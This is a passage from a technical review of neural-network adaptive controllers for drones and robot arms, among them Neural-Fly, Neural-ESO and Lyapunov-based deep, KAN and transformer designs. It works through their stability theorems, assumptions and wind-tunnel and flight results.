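The team also limited the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. They used spectral normalization, as Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) had done in *Neural Lander* for a drone that lands using a trained network. A weight matrix can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, and a ReLU unit never stretches anything, so the product of the layers' largest singular values is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalization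 rescales each matrix during training to keep this product at a chosen value. Without the limit, Shi and colleagues saw unexpected commands that could crash the drone.

The limit also helps with the circular equation described earlier, in which the command is an input to the network and also depends on the network's output. Both designs feed the network the previous step's motor commands. Shi and colleagues prove that, with the drone's state held fixed, the commands converge if the network's sensitivity to them is small enough, which is another contraction condition.

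O'Connell and colleagues rely on this result, but it only partly applies. Their force estimate is $\phi\hat{a}$, so it can be up to $|\hat{a}|$ times as sensitive as $\phi$, and $\hat{a}$ changes in flight. Training caps the length of the coefficient vector at 10, but the flight law doesn't limit it.

The landing theorem also relies on a doubtful assumption, that the motor command changes between steps by at most a constant times the tracking error. Taken literally, this means a drone with zero tracking error could never change its command, even on a curved path. Adding a constant to that limit would fix the assumption but loosen the guaranteed error bound.

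### The adaptation law and its theorem

In flight, Neural-Fly subtracts $\phi\hat{a}$ from the command and updates the coefficients by

$$\dot{\hat{a}} = -\lambda\hat{a} - P\phi^TR^{-1}(\phi\hat{a} - y) + P\phi^Ts,$$

$$\dot{P} = -2\lambda P + Q - P\phi^TR^{-1}\phi P.$$

Here $s$ is the filtered tracking error and $y$ is the measured aerodynamic force, computed from the drone's acceleration and thrust. The term $-\lambda\hat{a}$ is leakage. The next term corrects errors in the predicted force, and the last is the usual Lyapunov term. The matrix $P$ replaces a fixed learning rate, and the constant matrices $Q$ and $R$ determine how $P$ changes. Without the Lyapunov term, the law would be a Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating changing quantities from noisy measurements.

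(The supplement prints the discrete version of the law with a minus sign before the tracking term. With $s$ defined as in the article, that sign would undo the cancellation in the proof, though it may well be a misprint.)

The theorem says that the position error $\tilde{q}$ converges exponentially to a ball:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}|\tilde{q}| \le \sup_t\left[C_1|d| + C_2|\epsilon| + C_3\left(\lambda|a| + |\dot{a}|\right)\right].$$

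The representation error $d$ is the same as the reconstruction error, $\epsilon$ is the measurement noise, and $\dot{a}$ is the rate at which the best coefficients change as the wind changes. The theorem assumes that the desired path has bounded derivatives and that the stated equations describe the drone exactly.

It also requires $d$ and $\phi$ to stay bounded. A ReLU network's output can grow without limit as its inputs grow, so both conditions depend on the drone's speed staying bounded, which is the same circularity as in the robot-arm proof.

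### What replaces excitation

The theorem doesn't require persistence of excitation. With $\tilde{a} = \hat{a} - a$, the Lyapunov function is $V = s^TMs + \tilde{a}^TP^{-1}\tilde{a}$, where $M$ is the drone's mass, and its derivative contains

$$-2s^TKs - \tilde{a}^T\left(\phi^TR^{-1}\phi + P^{-1}QP^{-1}\right)\tilde{a}.$$

In a direction that the flight doesn't excite, $\phi^TR^{-1}\phi$ contributes nothing, but $P^{-1}QP^{-1}$ is still positive. O'Connell and colleagues correctly credit the leakage term for this, though its effect is indirect. The leakage in $\hat{a}$ cancels against the leakage in $P$, leaving no quadratic term. But without leakage, $P$ would grow forever in an unexcited direction, and $P^{-1}QP^{-1}$ would shrink to zero.

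As usual, leakage enlarges the bound, here through the term $\lambda|a|$. The reported gains are $\lambda = 0.01$ and a $Q$ of about 0.1. If $R$ is 1, a value chosen here for illustration, a single coefficient with a basis function held at 1 settles within about 3 percent of its correct value. A coefficient whose basis function stays at zero loses half its value in 69 seconds. But its entry in $P$ rises toward 5, compared with 0.31 for the excited coefficient, so the drone relearns it quickly once its basis function is nonzero again. This forgetting is milder than the kind ordinary leakage causes.

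### Flights in the wind tunnel

Caltech's tunnel has 1,296 separately controlled fans. The drone flew a figure-8, 2.5 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, once every 6.28 seconds. After a warm-up lap, the team averaged the position error over six laps. They compared six controllers, which shared the same proportional and derivative gains:

- a nonlinear controller that corrects lasting errors by integrating them
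- INDI, which estimates the missing force from measured acceleration
- L1 adaptive control
- Neural-Fly-Constant, which uses the same adaptation law with constants in place of the network
- Neural-Fly-Transfer, whose network learned from flights of a different drone weighing 1.5 kilograms
- Neural-Fly itself

| Mean position error (cm) | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | $8.5 + 2.4\sin t$ m/s |
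|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly-Constant | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly-Transfer | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including the three that were stronger than any in training. The fairest test of the network is to compare Neural-Fly with Neural-Fly-Constant, because the two controllers differ only in their basis functions. The network reduced the error by 22 to 43 percent in that comparison. The version trained on another drone did nearly as well, which suggests that what the network learned about wind applies to other quadrotors.

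Neural-Fly's lead over INDI shrank from 54 percent in still air to 14 percent at 12.1 metres per second, about twice the strongest training wind. O'Connell and colleagues report that the mismatch between predicted and measured forces grew at high wind speeds. This would explain the smaller lead, since INDI has no trained model that could become inaccurate.

The drone also flew through gates with about 10 centimetres of clearance in a 3.1-metre-per-second wind. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and a breeze of up to 4.9 metres per second, its mean error was 7.5 centimetres.

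### Putting numbers into the bound

O'Connell and colleagues never compute the bound. They call $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ bounded constants and give no values for them.

| Quantity in the bound | What the team measured or assumed |
|---|---|
| Representation error $d$ | They plotted predicted against measured force, but gave no maximum |
| Measurement noise $\epsilon$ | They set $R$ close to the noise level, without printing the value |
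| Size of the coefficients $a$ | They capped it at 10 in training only |
| Rate of change $\dot{a}$ | Zero in steady wind if the model is right; not measured in varying wind |
| Leakage rate $\lambda$ | They chose 0.01 |

The logs that O'Connell and colleagues released with the article include the measured force at each time step. Anyone could use them to fit the best coefficients to a completed flight and find the largest remaining error, although that error would include both $d$ and the noise.

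The printed gains are enough to evaluate one special case, in which the supplement sets $\phi$ to zero to show that the result holds without excitation. Here $d$ is the entire wind force, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $Q = 0.1$ the formula limits $|s|$ to $500|d| + |a|$. For a force of 0.1 newtons, that allows a filtered error of more than 50 metres per second. The loop in this case is $M\dot{s} = -Ks + d$, so the true limit is $|d|/K$, or 0.02 metres per second for a feedback gain of 5. The theorem gives a useful bound only with excitation. With one coefficient, a basis function held at 1 and $R = 1$, for example, the factor of 500 falls to about 1.8.

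In the varying-wind test, changes in the coefficients could matter more than leakage. If the coefficients follow the square of the wind speed, they change by up to 56 percent of their average value per second, while leakage contributes only 1 percent per second to the same bracket. The measured error rose from 5.3 centimetres in a steady wind of 8.5 metres per second to 6.9 centimetres in the varying wind. But the varying wind also reached 10.9 metres per second, so the test doesn't show how much of the increase came from faster changes and how much from a worse fit.

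O'Connell and colleagues write that tracking error scales linearly with representation error, in agreement with their theory. In the flights, both errors increase with the wind, but without values for $d$ the data can't show that the relationship is linear. The theory doesn't predict a linear relationship either, because it gives only an upper bound on tracking error.

In still air, the largest remaining cause of error may be delay, which the bound leaves out because the theorem assumes that the commanded force takes effect immediately. To reduce the error from 2.9 centimetres to 1 centimetre, the precision of the position measurements, the team recommends reducing delays in the code, the communications and the attitude control. The code and communications alone take 15 to 30 milliseconds, during which the drone travels 3 to 6 centimetres at the figure-8's top speed.

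### Correcting the trained model in flight

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation*, object that a shared set of basis functions may not exist for a sudden push, or for a gust combined with an unknown load. They also criticize earlier designs for ignoring the learning residual. That criticism only partly applies to Neural-Fly, whose theorem accounts for the residual but whose controller does nothing specific to remove it.

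Yang and colleagues' network uses a short history of states, and a feedback term corrects its force estimate. With ideal coefficients, the remaining estimation error depends on how fast the residual changes, not on its size. In simulation, the correction cut the tracking error from 15.8 to 8.3 centimetres. A variant that directly fitted the coefficients estimated forces even better but made the real drone oscillate. They explain that actuator delay kept the attitude controller from following such rapid commands. In *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees*, He, Choudhary and Shi (2024) instead let every layer adapt.

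*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) pairs a fixed network with an extended state observer. This kind of observer runs a model of the drone alongside the real one and treats the unknown disturbance as an extra state. When the model's position differs from the measured position, the observer adjusts its disturbance estimate. In Neural-ESO, the network predicts most of the disturbance and the observer estimates the rest. The network's training targets come from flights with the observer alone.

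The network's prediction changes as the drone moves, so it can disturb the observer, whose errors in turn disturb the drone. The proof therefore needs a small-gain condition, which requires each part of the loop to damp errors faster than the other feeds them in. With $L_N$ for the network's Lipschitz constant, the condition is

$$\lambda_e > \delta_e + \frac{(cL_N\lambda_c)^2}{\delta_o}, \qquad \lambda_o > 2cL_N + \delta_o + \delta_c + \frac{g^2}{\delta_e}.$$

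Here $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_o$ measure the damping in the tracking loop and the observer, and $\lambda_c$ reflects the size of the feedback gains. The constants $c$ and $g$ measure how strongly disturbances enter the Lyapunov functions of the observer and the tracking loop, respectively. The designer may choose any positive values for the $\delta$'s.

Zhang and colleagues leave this condition out of the theorem's hypotheses, although the proof depends on it. They say that suitable gains can always satisfy it, but they report neither their gains nor a check on the trained network.

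A short calculation for one axis shows that their claim is wrong. Let $P_o$ be the matrix in the observer's Lyapunov function, so that $c$ is the length of its last column. The observer's equations force $\lambda_o$ to be at most twice the size of the middle entry of that column, so $\lambda_o$ is less than $2c$. The second inequality then requires $L_N$ to be below 1, whatever the gains. Including the coupling with the tracking loop lowers this limit to about 0.41, but the main experiments used $L_N = 1.0$.

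The condition is only sufficient, so this doesn't show that the drone was close to instability. A less conservative analysis of the observer alone allows an $L_N$ of about a third of the observer's bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues also rescaled the network's inputs and outputs for training, so the constant may differ from 1.0 in physical units. They don't give the conversion, and without it we can't say that the theorem covers the network that flew.

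The flights tested altitude control near the ground, where air pushed down by the rotors adds lift. The baseline was PD control, which responds to the error and its rate of change. The landing values are average steady-state errors, and the figure-8 row gives root-mean-square errors.

| Altitude error (cm) | PD | PD and network | PD and observer | Neural-ESO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal landing | 10.95 | 2.49 | 1.84 | 0.37 |
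| Landing beside a slope | not reported | 3.74 | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| Fast figure-8 near the ground | 4.08 | 5.47 | 1.91 | 4.09 |

The network helped a great deal in the conditions it was trained for, but in both unfamiliar conditions the observer did better without it. Zhang and colleagues write that Neural-ESO still outperformed PD control on the figure-8, but the averages they report for the two are practically equal. After they retrained the network on 30 seconds of data from the new manoeuvre, the error fell to 0.89 centimetres, less than half that of the observer alone.

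They also varied the sensitivity limit, $L_N$. At 0.5, the error was 0.71 centimetres in a normal landing and 0.63 beside the slope. At 2.0, both errors were larger than at 1.0. If the reported values apply in physical units, only the lowest one tested, 0.2, could meet the small-gain condition. At that setting, the error was 2.73 centimetres in a normal landing and 1.69 beside the slope, both larger than the errors for the observer with no network.

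## Deep-network controllers of 2022 to 2026, and which assumptions they test

Neural-Fly trains its deep network on the ground and adjusts only 12 coefficients in flight. Since 2022, Warren Dixon's group at the University of Florida has published controllers that adjust every layer of a deep network while the machine runs. Earlier designs adjusted the output layer continuously and retrained the hidden layers occasionally on batches of data. *Lyapunov-based adaptive deep system identification for approximate dynamic programming* (Makumi, Patil and Dixon, 2025) points out that those designs came with no guarantee about what the hidden weights would learn.

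### One law for every layer

Collect all the weights in one vector $\theta$, and write $\Phi(x,\theta)$ for the network's output. The Jacobian $\Phi'$ is the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to every weight. For one hidden neuron, $\Phi = w\phi(vx)$, and the Jacobian has two entries, $\phi(vx)$ and $w\phi'(vx)x$. In a deeper network the chain rule supplies the entries layer by layer, as in backpropagation. With $\tilde\theta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$ for the weight error, the first-order expansion from the 1996 robot-arm design becomes

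$$\Phi(x,\theta^*) = \Phi(x,\hat\theta) - \Phi'(x,\hat\theta)\,\tilde\theta + R.$$

The Jacobian now does the job of the regressor, and the update law is

$$\dot{\hat\theta} = \mathrm{proj}\left(\Gamma\,\Phi'^T e\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is a matrix of learning rates and "proj" keeps the weights inside a chosen ball. The law cancels the term in $\tilde\theta$, as in the ideal proof. What remains is $R$, which the proof has to bound.

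Depth can make $R$ large. For example, a chain of four weights, $y = \theta_1\theta_2\theta_3\theta_4x$, with $x = 1$ and current weights of 0.1 outputs 0.0001, while the ideal weights of 1 give an output of 1. The linear term accounts for 0.0036 of the difference and $R$ for the other 0.9963, so the cancellation removes less than half a percent of the error. If all four weights start at zero, the Jacobian is also zero, so the network never starts learning.

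### A proof for a network of adjustable curves

The proof in *Lyapunov-Based Kolmogorov-Arnold Network (KAN) Adaptive Control* (Shen, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is short enough to follow in full. An ordinary network multiplies signals by adjustable weights and passes the sums through fixed functions. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network instead puts an adjustable curve on each connection and adds the curves' outputs at its nodes. In this design, each curve is a weighted sum of nine fixed functions, one smooth ramp and eight splines (smooth bumps made of cubic pieces). $\theta$ consists of the weights in these sums.

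The plant is $\dot{x} = f(x) + u + d(t)$, where $d$ is a disturbance, and the controller applies

$$u = \dot{x}_d - \Phi(x,\hat\theta) - k_e e - k_s\,\mathrm{sgn}(e).$$

The last term is the switching term of sliding-mode control. If $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the tracking error obeys

$$\dot{e} = -\Phi'\tilde\theta + R + \varepsilon + d - k_e e - k_s\,\mathrm{sgn}(e).$$

The Lyapunov function is $V = \tfrac12 e^Te + \tfrac12\tilde\theta^T\Gamma^{-1}\tilde\theta$. The update law cancels the first term of the error equation, and projection can only help $V$ to fall. As long as constants $\bar R$, $\bar\varepsilon$ and $\bar d$ bound the three unknown terms,

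$$\dot{V} \le -k_e|e|^2 - \left(k_s - \bar R - \bar\varepsilon - \bar d\right)|e|_1,$$

where $|e|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the error's components. If $k_s$ exceeds the sum of the three bounds, $V$ never rises, and an argument like Barbalat's lemma brings the tracking error to zero.

The bounds hold only in a limited region, so the proof must also keep the state there, which is where the 1996 robot-arm proof went wrong. Shen and colleagues stack $e$ and $\tilde\theta$ into one vector $z$ and choose a radius $\omega$. Since $V$ lies between $\beta_1|z|^2$ and $\beta_2|z|^2$, and doesn't rise while $|z| \le \omega$, any start with

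$$|z(0)| \le \omega\sqrt{\beta_1/\beta_2}$$

keeps $|z|$ at or below $\omega$ forever. The state then stays within $\omega + \bar{x}_d$ of the origin, where $\bar{x}_d$ is the largest size of the desired state. The designer fixes $\omega$ first, finds the bounds for that region and then sets $k_s$, so the argument isn't circular.

But it is demanding. With the paper's learning rate of 4.2, the square root is 0.49. The simulated plant has four states, each starting at random between −8 and 8, so a typical start is about 9 from the origin. That requires an $\omega$ of at least 19, and the network must fit $f$ at distances above 20, even though the desired path never goes beyond 3.

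The designer must also know in advance bounds on the disturbance, the ideal weights, the reconstruction error and the remainder. For the reconstruction error, Shen and colleagues cite a bound of $CG^{-4}$, where $G$ is the number of grid intervals for each curve. Doubling $G$ divides this bound by 16 regardless of the number of inputs, so they conclude that these networks escape the curse of dimensionality. But $C$ depends on the function and may grow with the number of inputs. The theorem behind the bound also requires that the function be composed exactly of smooth curves, and such curves may not exist if the function is only continuous.

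### What the simulation tested

The theorem requires $k_s$ to exceed only the disturbance bound, which is 0.1 in the simulation. Shen and colleagues set $k_s$ to 0.01, so the guarantee of zero error doesn't cover their simulation runs.

A value of $k_s$ that did satisfy the theorem might make the network unnecessary. No component of the simulated $f$ exceeds 5 in size, so a switching term with $k_s$ just above 5.1 would drive the error to zero from any starting point without a network. The network contributes to the guarantee only if $\bar R + \bar\varepsilon$ is smaller than the unknown function, and the four-weight chain shows that $R$ can be nearly as large as the function.

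| Mean over 20 runs | Tracking error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Arnold network | 0.288 | 1.04 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.292 | 1.31 |
| Ordinary deep network | 0.293 | 1.27 |

The tracking errors differ by less than their standard deviation of about 0.017. Much of each error may come from the start of the run, since an initial error of 9 that decays at the feedback rate of 11 per second contributes about 0.19 to the root-mean-square error over 100 seconds. The approximation errors differ by about a fifth, but the Kolmogorov-Arnold network has 576 weights and the ordinary network has about 109, based on its stated layer widths. Shen and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

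The initial weights were the set that gave the smallest approximation error in 1,000 simulations. Choosing them this way is sensible in a simulation study, but calculating the error requires the true $f$, so nobody could do it for a machine whose $f$ is unknown. It also weakens the paper's claim of learning "without prior data".

### A stronger claim, that the weights converge

Good tracking is not enough for Makumi and colleagues, who want a nearly optimal controller. Their method evaluates the learned model at states that the plant hasn't visited, so the model has to be right away from the path as well. Their update law is

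$$\dot{\hat\theta} = \Gamma_\theta\left(-k_\theta\hat\theta + \Phi'^TE\right).$$

Here $E$ is the difference between the network's output and a second estimate of $f$ from an observer that, like RISE feedback, integrates a switching term. The matrix $\Gamma_\theta$ changes with the data, as in least squares, and $k_\theta$ sets the leakage. The weights provably converge exponentially to a neighbourhood of their ideal values if the Jacobian is persistently exciting, with $\Phi'^T\Phi'$ replacing $\mu\mu^T$ in the excitation integral.

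The simulated task is to bring a two-state plant to rest. The network has seven hidden layers of seven neurons, with more than 300 weights. Once the plant and the weights have settled, the Jacobian is a constant matrix with two rows, so it can excite at most two directions. The plant settles after about 3 seconds, and from then on the condition fails in almost every direction. The paper doesn't report checking the condition.

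Makumi and colleagues say that leakage keeps the errors bounded even without excitation. In that case, their gain condition as printed requires $k_\theta$ to be more than twice an upper bound on the size of the Jacobian. The biases in the output layer alone make that size at least 1, so $k_\theta$ would have to exceed 2, but the simulation used 0.001. A tighter inequality in the proof would remove this requirement, but it wouldn't make the weights converge.

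The main result is a root-mean-square approximation error of 2.41, which is 49.85 percent lower than the 4.80 of a baseline that retrained its hidden layers once during the run. The new design's error settled within 3 seconds, while the baseline's took more than 8, so the reduction mostly reflects faster learning at the start. That is an advantage, but it is not evidence that hundreds of weights reached their ideal values.

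### Weights that no data can determine

Some networks cannot meet the excitation condition on any task. Take one ReLU neuron, $y = w\max(0, vx)$. Doubling $v$ and halving $w$ leaves the output unchanged for every $x$. A small step in the direction $(v, -w)$ therefore has no first-order effect on the output, and

$$v\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial v} - w\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial w} = 0.$$

The Jacobian vanishes in this direction, so at fixed weights the excitation integral has a zero eigenvalue no matter how the plant moves. In a larger network, each hidden ReLU unit adds one such direction in its incoming and outgoing weights.

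The blind direction depends on $v$ and $w$, so it turns while the weights are changing, and a window of time can contain a little excitation. As the weights settle, the direction stops turning and the excitation along it fades to zero. The condition requires the same minimum excitation in every window, so it is incompatible with the convergence it is supposed to ensure.

The theorem by Makumi and colleagues assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes this case. With $\tanh$ in place of the ReLU, the exact rescaling disappears, but two discrete symmetries remain. Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, or swapping two neurons, leaves the network's output unchanged. These symmetries give a layer of seven $\tanh$ neurons 645,120 equivalent weight settings. The settings are isolated points, so they create no blind direction, but "the ideal weights" then means any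 one of them.

Smoothness helps much less when signals are small, because $\tanh$ is almost a straight line near zero. A controller that holds a plant near zero operates in this range. At $vx = 0.1$, the neuron's sensitivity in the direction $(v,-w)$ is less than 1 percent of its output, and the excitation integral squares this sensitivity.

Spare neurons bring back blind directions even with smooth functions. If the unknown function is $\tanh(x)$ and the network has two neurons with hidden weights of 1, any output weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, so the data can't determine the individual weights. The usual advice is to enlarge the network to lower the reconstruction error, but this makes its weights harder to identify.

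Kolmogorov-Arnold networks also have directions in weight space that do not affect the output. The spline basis functions on each connection sum to 1 everywhere on their grid, so raising one incoming curve by a constant and lowering another by the same amount leaves the node's sum unchanged. These directions do not depend on the current weights, so they remain unexcited even as the weights change. The network that Shen and colleagues simulated has at least 50 such directions among its 576 weights. Their theorem still holds because it guarantees good tracking and nothing about the weights.

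*Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) draws the same distinction between continuous symmetries, which can make the Jacobian's integral singular, and discrete ones, which need not. It notes that a penalty on large weights can restore a unique best answer at some cost in accuracy. For the ReLU neuron with positive inputs and a correct product $vw$ of 1, minimising

$$(1-vw)^2 + \kappa(v^2+w^2)$$

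picks out $v = w$, but with a product of $1-\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the network's output is 10 percent too small.

Concurrent learning, which reuses stored data, doesn't solve the problem either. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) extends it to every layer, and requires the smallest eigenvalue of

$$\sum_i\Phi'^T(X_i,\hat\theta)\,\Phi'(X_i,\hat\theta)$$

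to stay above a positive constant, where the $X_i$ are recorded inputs. Every term uses the same current weights, so the loophole of turning directions closes, and for a ReLU network the sum is always singular. Each recorded input adds at most as many directions as the network has outputs, so a network with two outputs and 300 weights needs at least 150 records. The theorem also limits how large the initial weight error may be.

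### Bounds "in probability"

A gust or a sensor error may have no upper limit. If the noise is Gaussian, an arbitrarily large shock is possible, and no controller can guarantee that the error always stays below a fixed value. A stochastic design instead limits the probability of a large error, so it can cover kinds of noise that the earlier proofs exclude. However, the owner has to accept a stated risk, and the theorem does not cover what happens if the state leaves the region.

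Akbari, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, apply this approach to a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its inputs are the last 20 values of the state, the desired state and the tracking error, together with its own last 20 outputs. Their analysis gives an inequality of the familiar form: on average, $V$ changes at a rate of at most $-c_1V + c_2$. From this they conclude that

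$$P\left(\sup_{s\ge t}V(s)\ge\ell\right) \le \frac{V(0)}{m} + \frac{V(0)e^{-c_1t}}{\ell} + \frac{c_2}{c_1\ell},$$

where $m$ is the level of $V$ at the edge of the region.

This claim is too strong, because the left side covers all future time. For example, a boat's speed error might obey $\dot{e} = -e + \text{white noise}$ of unit strength, starting from zero. For $V = \tfrac12e^2$, the constants are $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = \tfrac12$. With $\ell = m = 5$, the formula gives at most a 5 percent chance that the error ever reaches 3.2. But because the noise never stops, the error is certain to reach 3.2 eventually, on average after somewhat less than two hours if time is in seconds.

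Two weaker bounds are correct. If the inequality holds everywhere, the probability at any single moment is at most the sum of the last two terms. Over a period of length $T$, the probability of reaching the level $m$ is at most $(V(0) + c_2T)/m$, which grows with $T$.

### A transformer in flight

Akbari and colleagues flew the controller outdoors on a commercial quadrotor for 240 seconds, around a figure-8 that was 15 metres long and 6 metres wide. The root-mean-square error was 0.2175 metres. Any four-minute flight that doesn't end in a crash has a bounded error, so the bounded error is weak evidence for the theorem, although they write that it validates it.

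The reported settings are a leakage constant of $10^{-6}$, a weight limit of 10 and a learning rate of 0.02. With these values, the smallest radius the theorem can give is more than 70, over 300 times the measured error, regardless of the reconstruction error and the noise. The theorem also requires the remainder $R$ to be so small on that region that the transformer would have to be almost exactly linear in its weights, which it is not.

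The assumption on the input gain also fails in the flight test. The theorem requires a known gain matrix of full row rank, which means the inputs can push every state independently. The test has six states (three positions and three velocities), but the controller sends only three velocity commands, so the gain matrix has six rows and three columns and can't have full row rank.

The paper reports no comparison flight with the network switched off. The drone's autopilot already converts velocity commands into motion, so feedback may account for most of the tracking accuracy. With the feedback gain of 0.8, a velocity mismatch of only 0.17 metres per second would produce the observed error without any learning. The flight does show that a small transformer can update all its weights on a real drone while sending about 20 commands per second.

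### Noise as a way to explore

*LyLA-Therm* adds random noise to the update law to explore more weight settings. The idea comes from the Langevin equation, which describes a particle jostled by the molecules of a fluid. A "temperature" sets the strength of the noise. In the simplest version, the temperature is proportional to the squared tracking error, so the noise weakens as tracking improves. The noise moves only the weights, and projection confines them, so a deterministic bound on the tracking error should be possible.

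In simulation, this version reduced the tracking error by 20 percent, from 0.0734 to 0.0586, and the approximation error from 7.26 to 5.77. At random points away from the path, the approximation error fell by 11 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and noise makes results vary between runs.

The printed control law also adds feedback to compensate for the noise. With the network's 995 weights and the reported settings, this feedback would have a gain of about 134, on top of the baseline's 100, so a fair test would include a run with the added feedback but no noise. Yet in every run, with or without noise, the tracking error is about 1/100 of the approximation error, as a gain of 100 alone would produce. The simulation may therefore have used a much smaller compensating term than the printed one. Whether or not it did, the improvement doesn't follow from the theorem, because noise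 appears in the proof only as a disturbance to overcome.

### Using physics, or adjusting only one layer

*Lyapunov-Based Physics-Informed Deep Neural Networks with Skew Symmetry Considerations* (Hart, Makumi and colleagues, 2025) uses separate networks to estimate a robot arm's inertia, Coriolis forces, gravity and friction. Under the laws of mechanics, the inertia matrix $M$ and Coriolis matrix $C$ satisfy $\xi^T(\dot{M}-2C)\xi = 0$ for every vector $\xi$. The update law penalises estimates that violate this relation.

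In simulation, the penalty improved the overall approximation by 19.87 percent, the estimate of the Coriolis matrix by 21.78 percent, and that of the inertia by only 4.84 percent. The inertia estimate may have improved less because the relation does not fix the scale of $M$ and $C$, so doubling both still satisfies it. For a single joint, any constant inertia with no Coriolis term also satisfies it.

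The design requires known bounds on each network's reconstruction error and on that error's derivative. Hart and colleagues propose choosing conservative values and testing them with heuristic methods such as random search. This is more than most papers offer, but the search needs a model of the arm to compare the networks with.

In *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025) at Caltech train a deep network beforehand to compensate for weakened actuators, then adapt only one of its layers during operation. To choose the layer, they add random numbers to each layer's weights in simulation and measure the average change in the tracking error. They pick the layer with the lowest average change.

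This score may not measure how useful it is to adapt a layer. The random numbers are as likely to be positive as negative, so any effect on the error that is proportional to the change in a weight averages out to zero. The score mainly reflects the curvature of the error with respect to the weights. A layer that could steadily reduce the error under a directed update may therefore score no better than a layer that has no effect on it.

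### Six sets of assumptions

The table covers the six 2025 designs described above. "Stated" means the paper assumes the condition, and "enforced" means the design makes it true.

| Design | Reconstruction error | Weights | Input gain | Excitation | Disturbances | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, Kolmogorov-Arnold | Bound stated | Limit on ideal weights stated; limit on estimates enforced | Set to 1, stated | Not needed | Known bound stated; simulated $k_s$ too small for it | Simulation |
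| Makumi and colleagues, near-optimal control | Bound stated | Limit on ideal weights stated; leakage | Known, stated | Stated for convergence of the weights; fails once the simulated plant rests | None in the model | Simulation |
| Akbari and colleagues, transformer | Bound stated | Chosen limit enforced on estimates | Known and of full row rank, stated; fails in the flight test | Not needed | Random noise of limited strength, stated | One outdoor flight, no baseline |
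| *LyLA-Therm*, Langevin noise | Bound stated | Chosen limit enforced on estimates | Known and of full row rank, stated | Not needed; noise added to explore | None in the plant | Simulation |
| Hart and colleagues, physics-informed | Known bounds stated; heuristic test suggested | Designer chooses a limit | Torque acts directly; known limits on inertia stated | Not needed for tracking | None in the model | Simulation |
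| Taheri and colleagues, one layer | Bound stated | Constant ideal weights stated; leakage | Known except for a partial loss of effect, stated | Not needed | Bounded and acting through the inputs, stated | Simulated spacecraft |

The table can't show how common each practice is, because the sample is only six papers, not randomly chosen, and five come from the Florida group. The six designs enforce limits on quantities that the computer controls, mainly the weight estimates, but the papers only state their assumptions about the plant. The one hardware test doesn't compare the controller with any other.

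The design by Taheri and colleagues allows the most uncertainty in the input gain. Each actuator may lose an unknown part of its effect, but it must keep the right sign and some minimum strength. The theorem does not cover a reversed control or an actuator that fails completely, and neither did the theorem for the X-15 redesign.

*Neural Network-Based Adaptive Event-Triggered Control for Dual-Arm Unmanned Aerial Manipulator Systems* (2026) adapts a network to control a two-armed drone, confines the weights by projection, and assumes known constants for the remaining error terms. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) uses leakage to bound the weights and gives the final tracking error as the reconstruction error divided by the feedback gain. That expression leaves out the weight error, as does the figure from the unfinished quadrotor proof.
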